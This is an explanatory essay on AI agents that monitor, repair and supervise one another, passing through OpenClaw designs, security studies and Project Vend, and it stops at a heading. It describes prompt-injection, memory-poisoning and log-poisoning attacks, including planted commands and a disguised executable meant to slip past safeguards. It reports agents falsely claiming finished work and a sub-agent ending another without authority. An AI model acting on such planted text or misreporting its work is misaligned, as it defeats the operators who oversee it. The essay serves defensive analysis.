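# AI agents that supervise and repair one another: how it works and where trust fails

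## What it means for one AI agent to maintain another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as write text. The model reads its context, picks an action such as running a command or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats the process. Some agents run for a single task, while others run day and night on a home computer or a rented server, where they answer messages, do scheduled jobs and keep notes from one conversation to the next.

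Long-lived agents break down, and someone has to notice and fix them. By default, this is the operator, the person or organisation that sets up an agent, holds its administrative rights and is responsible for it. Some operators with more than one agent now give part of this work to a supervisor agent, whose task includes watching, directing, approving or repairing another agent. The supervisor is often a sister agent, meaning one run by the same operator, frequently on the same model and framework.

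### The parts of a long-running agent

OpenClaw, an open-source framework released in November 2025, is a convenient example because it is widely used. Its central component, the gateway, is a program that runs continuously on the host machine and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), when a message arrives, the gateway gathers the chat history, the agent's skills (reusable instructions for particular jobs) and the list of permitted tools, then calls the language model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so everything that distinguishes one agent from another on the same model is stored in files and databases that the operator controls.

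Some of those files hold instructions. OpenClaw's official documentation page *Agent workspace* lists AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md for persona and limits, and USER.md for facts about the user. The gateway loads all three in every session. Others hold persistent memory, which an agent saves to files or databases in one session and reads as context in later ones. OpenClaw keeps a curated long-term file, MEMORY.md, and a dated log for each day. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, points out that the agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions.

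An agent acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser, the file system and outside services. Many of these tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system. OpenClaw stores credentials and configuration in a separate directory from the workspace, but this does more to keep files organized than to protect them. Shapira and colleagues note that on a personal machine with default settings, an agent can reach all the local files, credentials and services.

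The last part is the scheduled check-in, which lets an agent act without waiting for a message. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documents the older design, in which the gateway prompted the agent every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist called HEARTBEAT.md and either deal with what it found or reply that all was well. OpenClaw has since retired that mechanism, and new installations get an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check" at the same interval, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* explains. The old name can mislead people who know the term from server administration, where a heartbeat signals that a machine is alive, because OpenClaw's heartbeat was the agent checking its inbox and calendar. If the gateway went down, the heartbeats stopped and nothing reported that they were missing.

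### Prompt injection

All these parts feed text to one model, which creates the weakness behind most attacks on agents. Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written so that the agent takes it as an instruction. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example. A user asks an agent to summarise a webpage that contains hidden text telling the agent to disclose what is in its context. The agent treats that text as part of its job and complies. The attacker needs no account on the machine. An agent is compromised when someone steers its behaviour without the right to do so.

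A long-running agent faces an added risk because injected text can end up in its memory or instruction files and return in every later session. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tested attacks through instruction files, memory files and skills. They succeeded more than 60% of the time on average against OpenClaw and a similar framework, Nanobot, and over 20% of the time against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. On older prompt-injection benchmarks, the paper found attack success rates of 1% or less for two recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A good score on those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent that keeps its own instructions on disk is secure.

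### Five things "managing an agent" can mean

Operators use words like "supervise" and "manage" loosely. At least five activities go under those names, and they require very different rights.

1. Checking that it is alive. The checker asks the operating system whether the process exists, or sends a request to a health address and waits for an answer. The second test is better, because a hung process exists but answers nothing. Neither shows that the agent is doing useful work. Lavery (2026), in *The Ops Layer That Keeps Your OpenClaw Agents Alive*, describes sessions that appeared to be running while producing no text at all.

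2. Restarting it. This takes permission to stop and start a process. It cures crashes and hangs. It leaves every file as it was, so an agent with a broken configuration comes back broken.

3. Repairing its files or configuration. One of Lavery's examples shows why this can take some thought. An update reset the settings that let agents run commands, so they stopped to ask permission for each one and waited all night. Correcting the general rule did not always help, because an agent with its own, empty list of allowed commands ignored the general rule. A repairer needs write access to the things that determine how the agent behaves, and whoever can fix those can also take the agent over.

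4. Assigning and approving its work. The supervisor hands out tasks, reviews results, or answers when the agent asks whether it may do something. It can do all this by message, without touching a file.

5. Ending it. Killing the process is seldom enough, since many installations restart a dead process automatically. Ending an agent for good means disabling whatever would revive it, withdrawing its credentials, and deciding what happens to its memory.

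A watchdog can do the first two. Here, a watchdog is a fixed program, with no language model, that checks whether a process is alive and restarts it. Fixed programs can also do some repairs. For example, OpenClaw ships a "doctor" command that finds and corrects known faults in its configuration. A model becomes useful when nobody has written a script for the fault.

OpenClaw also has a built-in system agent for setup and repair, so repair by a model is already a standard feature. That agent works through a fixed set of typed operations, such as changing one named setting, and the software records each change it applies. A person talking to it directly must approve lasting changes. But when another agent passes on the request and that agent's session has full access, permitted changes go through automatically by default. The system agent cannot run the "doctor" repairs, because they might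 rewrite the connection to the model it is running on. This restriction is a fair argument for a repairer that runs outside the system it repairs.

### Who holds power over whom

In a one-way arrangement, the supervisor can check, restart or repair the other agent, but the other agent can't do the same to the supervisor. In mutual maintenance, each of two or more agents can restart or repair another. The one-way design leaves the supervisor unwatched, and mutual maintenance fixes this by giving every agent in the group access to another.

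Clear reports of mutual maintenance are harder to find than recommendations of it. The newsletter essay *Why Your Personal AI Should Have a Supervisor* urges readers to run OpenClaw alongside Hermes Agent, a framework from the company Nous Research, and "let them supervise each other". But in the incident it offers as proof, only Hermes repairs OpenClaw. An automatic update broke the API key settings of engineer Mejba Ahmed's OpenClaw agent. Hermes, which polled OpenClaw every 30 seconds, noticed the failure within four seconds, read the error logs, patched the file and restarted the process, for a total downtime of eleven seconds. That leaves seven seconds for the diagnosis and repair, which is quick enough to invite some doubt. The story is also second-hand, and the essay ends by promoting an installation manual for the same setup.

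A parent agent's relationship to its sub-agents is different again, although people often describe it in the same terms. The parent starts a sub-agent for one piece of work, such as a search or a code review. OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* describes the usual pattern, in which each sub-agent runs in its own session, reports its result to whoever requested it, and by default has no tools for sending messages or managing sessions. The parent mostly does the fourth and fifth kinds of management, assigning and ending. It has little to maintain because a sub-agent that fails can be replaced with a new one. Repair is more worthwhile for a sister agent with months of memory, its own credentials and people who depend on it.

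### A watcher instance, step by step

The simplest working example of one-way supervision is a second copy of OpenClaw whose only job is to look after the first. claw-log's *The Watcher pattern*, a how-to guide for operators, sets one up on the same machine. The watcher has its own network port and its own profile, which keeps its configuration, sessions and workspace separate. The guide uses a free model for the watcher because it only has to run a few commands and report back. The watcher's AGENTS.md file lists the commands for restarting the main agent, showing its logs and checking the machine's memory and disk.

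In the basic version the operator texts the watcher from a phone: the main agent is down, restart it. An optional scheduled job removes the operator from the routine cases. Every five minutes the watcher does the following:

1. It requests the main agent's health address and expects a success code within ten seconds.
2. If none comes, it restarts the container, the isolated environment in which the main agent runs.
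3. It waits 30 seconds and checks again.
4. If the agent is still down after two attempts, it sends the operator a message asking for manual intervention.

The watcher runs as a separate process on the same machine as the main agent, so it survives if the agent crashes but not if the machine does. If the watcher stops, the operating system restarts it after ten seconds, acting as a plain watchdog for the model-driven one.

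None of those four steps needs a language model. Lavery's version is a shell script that pings the gateway every five minutes, restarts it if it doesn't respond, runs a repair script if the restart fails, and gives up with a notification after three failures in 15 minutes. The watcher adds conversation, so an operator away from a keyboard can ask what the logs show. A wrong setting can break either version. The claw-log guide, for example, puts the main agent on port 18789 but has the watcher check port 18790. Unless the operator's container maps one port to the other, the watcher will treat a healthy agent as dead and restart it every five minutes.

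OpenClaw's *Multiple gateways* recommends a similar setup, the "rescue bot", which can debug the main agent and change its configuration as well as restart it. It also recommends giving the rescue bot its own Telegram account, so that it stays reachable when the main bot's channel fails and the operator can easily keep everyone else out. The claw-log guide lets both agents share one Discord bot.

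### A recovery ladder that ends in a model

A more ambitious design keeps the model in reserve. In *I Built a Self-Healing AI System Using Claude Code as Emergency Doctor*, a developer who posts as ramsbaby describes four levels of response to an OpenClaw gateway that kept crashing at three in the morning.

At the first level, a watchdog checks the gateway's process every 180 seconds and restarts it if it has died. At the second, a health check tests every five minutes whether the gateway returns a success code, which catches a process that is running but no longer responding. After three failures, the third level opens a Claude Code session in an unattended terminal. Claude Code has 30 minutes to read the logs, diagnose the problem and attempt a repair. It has full access to the system, and the launch command turns off its usual permission requests. If the session fails, the fourth level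 alerts the operator on Discord. In a later description, in *Show HN*, ramsbaby places OpenClaw's automatic "doctor" repair before the model, so the system uses the model only after the fixed remedies fail.

This order is sensible because a restart is cheap and changes no files, while a model with full access is slow, costs money and can alter anything. The model is then used only for faults that the earlier steps failed to fix.

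Operators build these systems so they can spend less time watching their agents. The problems they describe are believable, such as agents that stop responding overnight, updates that change a setting without notice, and scheduled jobs that are disabled automatically after repeated errors. Their reports of success warrant more caution. In a post announcing the software, ramsbaby reports a 99% recovery rate over three months, a drop in average recovery time from 45 minutes to three, and 17 consecutive crashes handled, but these are one person's figures for one machine.

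They also suggest that the model does less of the repair work than the title implies. The project's test instructions, also by ramsbaby, have the tester inject a configuration error and wait about eight minutes for the system to escalate to Claude Code. If failures that reach the model take at least eight minutes and the average over all failures is three minutes, then at most three in eight failures can have reached it. Restarts and fixed scripts must have resolved the rest. Similarly, most of Lavery's overnight failures end with a restart and a repair script. A model-driven repairer is probably useful for only a minority of faults, and an operator who grants it full access should weigh that access against this limited benefit.

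### The *Agents of Chaos* study

Operators' reports mostly concern breakdowns. *Agents of Chaos* is one of the most detailed records of people trying to turn such agents against their operators or each other. In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents, each running around the clock on its own virtual machine with persistent storage, a Discord connection and an email account. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Claude Opus 4.6 on a second server. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to break them. In the study, the "owner" is the operator, and a "non-owner" is anyone without administrative rights.

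The result is eleven main case studies and five more in which the attack failed. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to estimate how often these failures happen, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. A successful attack therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it would cause a failure. A failed attack shows even less, because a variant might still work. One impersonation attack failed for several researchers before someone found a variant that succeeded.

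The setup was also more permissive than OpenClaw's developers advise. Their security guidance assumes a single trusted operator for each gateway, but in this study many people, some of them hostile, could address the same agent. The agents had unrestricted command lines and, in some cases, full administrator rights on their machines. The study is therefore a poor guide to carefully locked-down installations, but a better one to home-made installations such as ramsbaby's ladder, which switches off permission requests and gives the repairing agent at least as much freedom.

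The agents were also less independent than "autonomous agent" suggests. People started most of their actions. Scheduled jobs often failed before a software upgrade on February 10, and a human usually noticed the failure and restarted the job.

The ninth case shows what agents can gain from helping each other. Doug had learned, with human help, to download research papers, and the researchers prompted it to teach Mira. Doug first sent a download command without accounting for differences between their machines. Mira had no web browser installed, and the file it fetched was only 1.9 kilobytes, far too small for a paper. The file was a CAPTCHA page, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Mira reported both problems and asked how Doug dealt with them. Doug replied that its own download had gone through without a CAPTCHA, perhaps by luck, and suggested asking the operator for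 the file, trying an alternative address for the same archive, or using a browser. It then posted the script for its own browser setup. Mira tried the alternative address, and the download worked.

This is a single episode, started by a human, between two agents on the same model, but it is a fair example of the benefit. A watchdog could not have helped Mira, because Mira's process was healthy. Doug had learned what Mira needed to know through trial and error, and no manual contained it. Mira's checking mattered just as much, since an agent that accepted the first download as a success would have reported having a paper it did not have. Shapira and colleagues describe the exchange as one of high trust, with an "absence of defensive behavior". Mira tested whether Doug's suggestions worked but did not question whether it should be running another agent's commands.

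## Why an agent that can repair another can also take it over

The case for treating repair as a form of control has three premises:

1. Repair beyond a restart needs write access to an agent's instructions, memory, configuration or credentials.
2. Whoever can write to these largely controls the agent.
3. The repairer can itself be compromised, for instance by hostile text in the logs of the agent it is repairing.

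If all three hold, a compromise can spread in both directions between a repairer and the agent it repairs. A compromised repairer can rewrite the agent, and a compromised agent can steer its repairer through the logs. The agent can do this even when the operator meant the supervision to be one-way, because a repairer has to read about a fault before fixing it. In 2025, Johann Rehberger described such a loop between coding agents in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, where one hijacked agent could change another's settings and the other could then do the same to it.

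### Repairs that need no free write access

The first premise seems nearly true by definition, since fixing a file means changing it. OpenClaw's rescue bot has its own configuration, state directory and workspace. This keeps it and the main bot from accidentally overwriting each other, but doesn't prevent either from accessing the other's files. For stronger isolation between agents, OpenClaw advises operators to run them under separate operating-system users or on separate machines. A rescue bot set up that way could not repair the main bot until the operator restored its access.

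Many repairs, however, only restore something that worked before, and a fixed program can do that. OpenClaw's *Config validation and checks* describes one such program. Before OpenClaw saves a new configuration, it compares the new version with the last copy known to work, and rejects the change if required fields have disappeared or the file has shrunk sharply. If someone breaks the file by editing it directly, the "doctor" command can restore the last working copy and set the broken one aside for inspection. An agent that can only trigger this command can choose when to restore the file, but not what the restored file contains.

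Restoring an agent could bring back a harmful setting, because the checks look at the file's format and size, and a harmful setting in the right format could pass them and be saved in the copy. Restoring a saved configuration also doesn't renew an expired credential, and restoring memory from a backup loses whatever the agent has learned since. Some of the old state may also survive the restore. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment on seven families of open-weight models in which an agent abandoned a line of work and removed it from the prompt. Traces of it stayed in the model server's cache and changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25.

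Another option is to let the repairer change only a few settings. OpenClaw has a tool that lets an agent change the gateway's configuration, and until version 2026.4.23 the tool relied on a list of forbidden settings. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the list did not keep up as the configuration grew. A hijacked model could therefore change how the gateway ran commands or forwarded credentials, and the changes would survive a restart. The developers replaced the list with a short list of permitted settings, and the tool now refuses changes to any others. The permitted settings are some prompt and model options and the rules for when an agent responds to mentions.

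That change also prevents some repairs an operator would want. In Lavery's example, an update reset command permissions that are not on the short list, so an agent limited to this tool could not restore them. The restriction applies only to that tool. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent run commands on its host without approval, and an agent with that access could presumably edit the configuration file directly.

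The first premise is therefore too broad, because restoring an earlier state or choosing from a short list of permitted settings can fix some faults. It still holds for many of the faults nobody foresaw, which are the main reason to use a model as a repairer.

### What an altered file does to an agent

In its security guidance, OpenClaw advises operators to treat anyone who can modify the gateway's state or configuration as a trusted operator, and to treat skill folders as trusted code. One reason is that many of an agent's restrictions exist only as text in its instruction files, so anyone who can edit those files can remove them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software.

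Models do sometimes refuse planted instructions, though, and Wang, Tu and colleagues measured how often they do so in *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026). Their benchmark, CIK-Bench, is named after three kinds of stored content: capability (skills), identity (persona, owner's profile and operating rules) and knowledge (mainly long-term memory). They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and local files. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent would do harm, such as emailing out a passport scan or refunding every recent charge.

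In each attack, the researchers first planted false content and then, usually in a new session, sent a request that would trigger the harm. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking. With nothing planted, the agent did so in 24.6% of cases on average across four models. The average rose to 74.4% with planted knowledge, 68.3% with planted capabilities and 64.3% with planted identity content.

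These averages understate what a repairer could do. In the main test, the attacker often had to talk the agent into changing its own files, and the agent sometimes declined. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accepted only 65.4% of the changes to its identity files. A repairer with write access does not have to ask. Wang and colleagues also measured what happened once the content was already in place, which comes closest to the repairer's position:

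| Content in place | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | 26.7% | 36.7% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| False entry in long-term memory | 98.3% | 100.0% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Altered identity or instruction file | 93.1% | 91.5% | 76.2% | 60.8% |
| Instruction in a skill's description | 75.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
| Hidden command in a skill's script | 100.0% | 98.6% | 77.1% | 100.0% |

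Opus 4.6 almost never followed an instruction hidden in a skill's description, but it acted on false memories 80% of the time, probably because a false memory looks like an ordinary fact about the owner, while an order seems out of place in a skill's documentation. In one scenario, the researchers added a note to MEMORY.md that the owner regularly refunded recent charges. When someone then asked for "the usual refund pass", the agent issued a batch of refunds that it would otherwise have stopped to confirm.

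An agent usually runs a skill's script without reading it, so the model has no chance to object to what it does. One skill in the study looked up the user's IP address and reported it correctly while deleting the agent's whole workspace in the background. CIK-Bench did not test changes to configuration or credentials, but the same reasoning should hold, since the gateway applies a changed setting whether or not the model would approve.

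The researchers also tested several defences, mainly on Sonnet 4.5. The best was a skill containing a safety checklist for the agent to go through before any consequential action. It cut the success rate from 85.4% to 9.2% for identity attacks and from 89.2% to 17.5% for knowledge attacks, but only from 88.5% to 63.8% for capability attacks. The skill had to be loaded at the start of every session. When the researchers only installed it, the agent did not open it unprompted, and identity attacks still succeeded 76.2% of the time.

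These defences would do little against a hostile repairer, because they are text in the agent's files. The checklist is in the skills folder and the others are additions to AGENTS.md or MEMORY.md, so a repairer with write access can delete them. One of the defences is a rule that the agent must get approval before changing its own files. Across the four models, it cut the share of malicious changes the agent accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also blocked at least 86% of legitimate updates on every model. The rule covers only changes the agent makes itself, so it would not stop a repairer that edits the files from outside.

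CIK-Bench covers one framework, 12 hand-written scenarios and four models that newer ones have since replaced, so its percentages may not carry over to current agents. The harm also depended on a later request, which an attacker who has only altered a memory file must wait for someone to make. A supervisor that also assigns work can make the request itself. With those qualifications, the evidence supports the second premise well. A planted script gives nearly complete control over whatever it can reach, while the control gained from planted text depends on the model and on where the text is placed.

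### Hostile text in the logs

When a user's input causes an error, the program often copies that input into the error message it logs. Anyone who can use the service can therefore put text in the log, even though the log looks like the machine's own record. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should assume attackers can do this and treat a log that a language model reads as untrusted input.

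*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested how debugging agents respond to such text. The benchmark has 32 hostile entries and 10 harmless ones, in formats from Amazon's cloud service. One hostile entry reports a permissions failure and cites a numbered company procedure for fixing it, which is to run a command that grants broad access rights. Shah tested each of eight models five times on every entry, using tools that intercepted commands instead of running them.

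When the prompt told the models to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. GPT-4o's response also depended on how the command was disguised. It resisted an entry marked "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" in all five trials, but followed the one citing a company procedure in all five.

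Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but in 19.4% of trials it ran another dangerous command that it had come up with itself. It never did so on the harmless entries, which suggests that hostile log text can push a model into risky repairs even when the model rejects the planted one. Microsoft's security filter caught one of the 32 hostile entries and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same attacks outside a log.

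Shah's agents could issue any command, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for a locked-down system. There is also some evidence from real companies. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, the security company Tenet sent fake reports to Sentry, a service that collects software errors, and coding agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code after reading the reports.

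*Log poisoning in AI agents* (Kerkhofs, 2026) reports a similar weakness in OpenClaw. Anyone who could reach a gateway over the network could write almost 15 kilobytes of text into its log, which OpenClaw may read when troubleshooting itself. In the test, the agent recognised the planted text as an attack and refused to act on it, and the developers fixed the flaw before Kerkhofs published. Their advisory, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk*, describes the impact as limited for anyone who does not feed logs to a language model or other automation. However, operators do feed logs to a language model when they set up a repairer.

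Repairing a hijacked agent can also expose the repairer to the attack. OpenClaw saves session transcripts to disk, and a repairer investigating strange behaviour would naturally read them. Those transcripts may contain the text that hijacked the first agent. If both agents run on the same model, that text may also hijack the repairer, because it has already worked on that model once.

### Status codes instead of free text

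An operator can close this route by giving the repairer fixed status codes, because an outsider cannot write an instruction into a code. OpenClaw's connection check already reports some warnings this way, with one code for a failed tunnel and another for missing permissions.

This works only if ordinary software produces the codes. If a model reads the log and picks the code, an attacker can try to make it pick the wrong one. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) considers a model that has no tools and only labels security events, summarises incidents or recommends a response. The attacker has no credentials and can only send traffic to a public service, but may still get the model to label an attack harmless or recommend doing nothing, which can delay the people who would have stopped the attack.

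A compromised agent could also trigger a genuine code, for example by damaging its own configuration. This would set off only a repair that the operator has already allowed, which gives the agent much less power than free control of the repairer. The main drawback of codes is that someone has to foresee each fault. If the only codes are "configuration invalid" and "credential expired", the repairer cannot work out why an agent with neither problem has stopped answering its email.

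A compromise is to let the repairer read everything but change nothing. When Shah told the models to report their findings and not execute any fixes, seven of the eight ran the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 30.0%. Taking away the tools would be safer than telling the models not to use them. The operator would then have to make the repair, perhaps relying on a report that the attacker had influenced.

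The argument therefore applies in full to a repairer that reads raw logs and can write to any file, like the Claude Code session at the third level of ramsbaby's recovery ladder. Fixed codes largely prevent the broken agent from compromising the repairer, but the repairer can still be compromised by its own messages or a webpage and then compromise the agent. Allowing only restores largely prevents that second step. A compromised repairer could still withhold a repair or keep rolling the agent back, but it could not give the agent new instructions. An operator who applies both restrictions has something close to a watchdog, which cannot repair unforeseen faults. Since restarts and fixed scripts seem to resolve most faults, that will often be a reasonable tradeoff.

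### The power to end another agent

Stopping an agent takes less access than taking it over. Permission to restart a process usually includes permission to stop it and leave it stopped, unless a fixed program carries out the restart as a single operation. An agent that can write to another's configuration doesn't need restart permission, because it can make the configuration invalid, and the gateway will then not start. The loss is most serious when the stopped agent was monitoring the others.

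In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) studied this power among sub-agents. They assumed an attacker had already compromised one agent and asked what that agent could do to the rest. They attacked OpenClaw in an isolated container, with mostly default settings plus command-line access, and repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors: MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. They also compared OpenClaw's design with those of Hermes and another open-source framework, Agent Zero. They found two weaknesses in how sub-agents handle memory, as well as problems with termination and access to tools.

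Their rule for termination treats the agents as a family tree, with the main agent at the root:

Terminate(a, b) ⇒ kill ∈ κ(a) and ((a, b) ∈ E or a = a₀)

Here κ(a) is the set of capabilities that agent a holds, E is the set of parent–child pairs, and a₀ is the main agent. One agent may end another only if it has the capability to end agents and is either the other's direct parent or the main agent. An operator can make explicit exceptions.

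To test the rule, the researchers had the main agent start two sub-agents. One, the reporter, gave the price of Bitcoin every 30 minutes and could hold a conversation. The other, the tracker, updated the price every ten seconds for an hour. The researchers told the reporter, in plain language, to terminate the tracker. The reporter found the tracker and stopped it without asking the main agent, although it was neither the tracker's parent nor the root.

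The test shows that a check is missing, but not how easily an outsider could exploit the gap, because the researchers gave the order directly and report no success rates for this or any other attack. The rule is also their own proposal. OpenClaw's guidance treats all the agents on one gateway as belonging to a single trusted operator, so OpenClaw never promised to protect sibling agents from each other. All five further models reproduced the behaviours, which supports the researchers' view that the fault lies in the framework. Hermes and Agent Zero escaped this attack only because they have no conversational sub-agents.

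Under this rule, sister agents that the operator set up separately may not end each other by default, because neither is the other's parent or the root of the other's tree. For them to maintain each other, the rule would need an explicit exception in each direction.

By default, OpenClaw gave sub-agents every tool except four for managing sessions, even when their job was small. A sub-agent could therefore run commands, change files, browse the web and use any installed plugin. Cai and colleagues started one for an unrelated purpose and pointed it to a program disguised as an MP3 file. On their instructions, it made the file executable, ran it, and set it to start at every login. The framework did not intervene at any step. The disguise was meant to get past the model vendor's safeguards, so the model might have refused a more obvious version.

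### A registry of fixed capabilities

To fix both problems, Cai and colleagues propose an "Agent Capability Registry". This is an external authorization check, a rule that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model concludes. When an agent creates a sub-agent, it registers the tools and powers that the sub-agent's role requires. The agent can grant only what it has, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. The software checks every action against the entry and blocks any that the entry doesn't allow. An agent can end only the sub-agents it created, so the price reporter's attempt would fail or go to the main agent for approval.

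The researchers argue for the registry but report no trial of it. They state as a theorem, without proof, that a sub-agent's access never exceeds its registry entry. This follows almost directly from the design, but it assumes that every action passes through the check and that someone has matched each role to the right tools. The guarantee also doesn't cover the main agent, so it offers no protection if an attacker compromises that agent. Sister agents on separate gateways have no common parent to register them, so the operator would have to do it.

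Repairers are especially hard to govern with the registry. Because entries never change, a repairer that meets an unforeseen fault cannot gain the extra permission it needs. The operator could register it with command-line access from the start, but a command line can stop a process or rewrite a file without using any tool labelled "terminate" or "configure". The registry would allow these actions as permitted commands unless it also inspected what each command did.

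## How far one agent's judgement of another can be trusted

Tight permissions limit what a supervisor agent can do, but the supervisor still has to judge whether the other agent is healthy, whether its work is finished and whether its requests deserve approval. Its verdict can fail in three ways:

1. It lacks the facts. The supervisor reads a message reporting that a backup ran, but has no access to the disk where the backup should be.
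2. It shares the other agent's blind spots. The supervisor has the facts and overlooks the same thing the other agent overlooked.
3. It does not act on what it sees. The supervisor identifies the problem and approves the request anyway.

More access helps with missing facts but does little to prevent the other two failures. All three occurred when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put one agent in charge of another.

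### A shopkeeper and its manager

In 2025 Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shopkeeper agent, Claudius, lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free goods. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash managed Claudius.

Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message Cash ruled that every financial decision needed its approval and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%.

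After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved. But Cash granted about eight in nine of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers, refusing just over a hundred. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. These gave up the full price rather than part of it, so the fall in discounts makes Cash look stricter than it was.

The two agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had been chatting all night and had drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". In one exchange they congratulated each other on nearly 13 hours of supposed triumphs. Anthropic eventually stopped this with more forceful prompts.

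The shop did start to make money, but Anthropic concludes that this "may have been in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it". The evidence doesn't show whether the CEO helped, because other things changed over the same period. Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better search tools and customer records, and added each item's purchase cost to its inventory list. The staff had also begun to tire of haggling. Anthropic reports no comparison shop that had these changes but no CEO.

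Anthropic gives more credit to procedure. One of the most effective changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. Another agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom merchandise, was more successful than Cash, and Anthropic thinks the clear separation of roles helped. Cash mainly contributed a second opinion from the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic found that Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies.

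### Reports of work that never happened

A supervisor that only reads what another agent writes will often be misinformed, because agents report work as finished when it is not. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, documents this repeatedly. In its first case, the agent Ash reported that it had deleted a secret by resetting its email client, but the data was still recoverable. In the seventh, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again each time someone new addressed it.

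Operators see the same thing in ordinary use. *Why I built Neutron* (Junee, 2026) describes running three companies with OpenClaw for six weeks while keeping a log of its mistakes. In one entry, an agent had recorded in the project's documentation that it ran a database tool, although its copy of the project lacked the packages the tool needed. Junee then made it a permanent rule to "never trust agent self-reports for docs". Junee later built and promoted a replacement for OpenClaw, and so had a reason to dwell on its failures, but the log entries are dated and specific.

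A supervisor should check the files, processes and outside records that the work was supposed to change. If an agent reports that it sent an email, the supervisor can look for the message in the mail server's records. If the agent reports that it repaired a configuration, the supervisor can run the validator and send a test request.

An agent's report on its work comes from the model that did the work, so whatever caused an error in the work can also cause one in the report. An agent that mistakes an error message for a success will carry on and report that the command worked. A compromised agent can report anything. The supervisor can instead check the system's state, which usually needs only read access and so gives it no power to change the other agent.

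State checks also fail if they test the wrong thing. Junee's program for starting sub-agents logged a success as soon as the process launched, without confirming that the sub-agent was working. Once, four launches failed before one worked.

A record can also be out of date. Junee approved a piece of work, and the agent noted this in its daily log but did not update the project file that fed a dashboard. Later the agent found the work marked "done" in the log and "pending" on the dashboard, relied on the dashboard, and raised the finished task again. A supervisor needs to know which record is authoritative, and that record should preferably be one that the agent being checked can't edit.

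Junee eventually moved some of these checks into code. OpenClaw had relied on written rules, which the agent sometimes skipped even after reading them. The replacement is a short program that inspects each turn and won't let the agent finish until it has called the tool that sends its answer to the user. At one point the program looked for the wrong tool name, but that kind of bug is easier to deal with than a model's occasional lapse, because someone can find the faulty line and correct it.

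### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

System state can show whether a job was done, but not whether it was a good idea. During Project Vend, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither Claudius nor Cash saw a problem, and Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds. Cash's approval made the plan look safer, but another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts.

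Simple arithmetic gives the cost of this kind of overlap. Suppose each of two agents misses a fault with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their misses. When r is 0, knowing that one agent missed the fault gives no information about the other. When r is 1, they miss exactly the same faults. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance. The second is the covariance, which measures the extra overlap. By definition, it equals r times the product of the standard deviations of the two agents' misses, and both standard deviations are √(p(1 − p)) when the miss rates are equal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general version for agents with different error rates.

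Dividing by p gives the chance that the supervisor misses a fault the other agent has already missed. The chance that it catches the fault is then (1 − p)(1 − r). For agents that each miss 10% of faults:

| Correlation r | Both miss the fault | Share of the agent's misses that the supervisor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

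An operator who assumes that the two agents' errors are independent expects both to miss one fault in a hundred. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both agents miss between five and six in a hundred, and the supervisor catches fewer than half of the faults that the other agent misses.

### How correlated models' errors are

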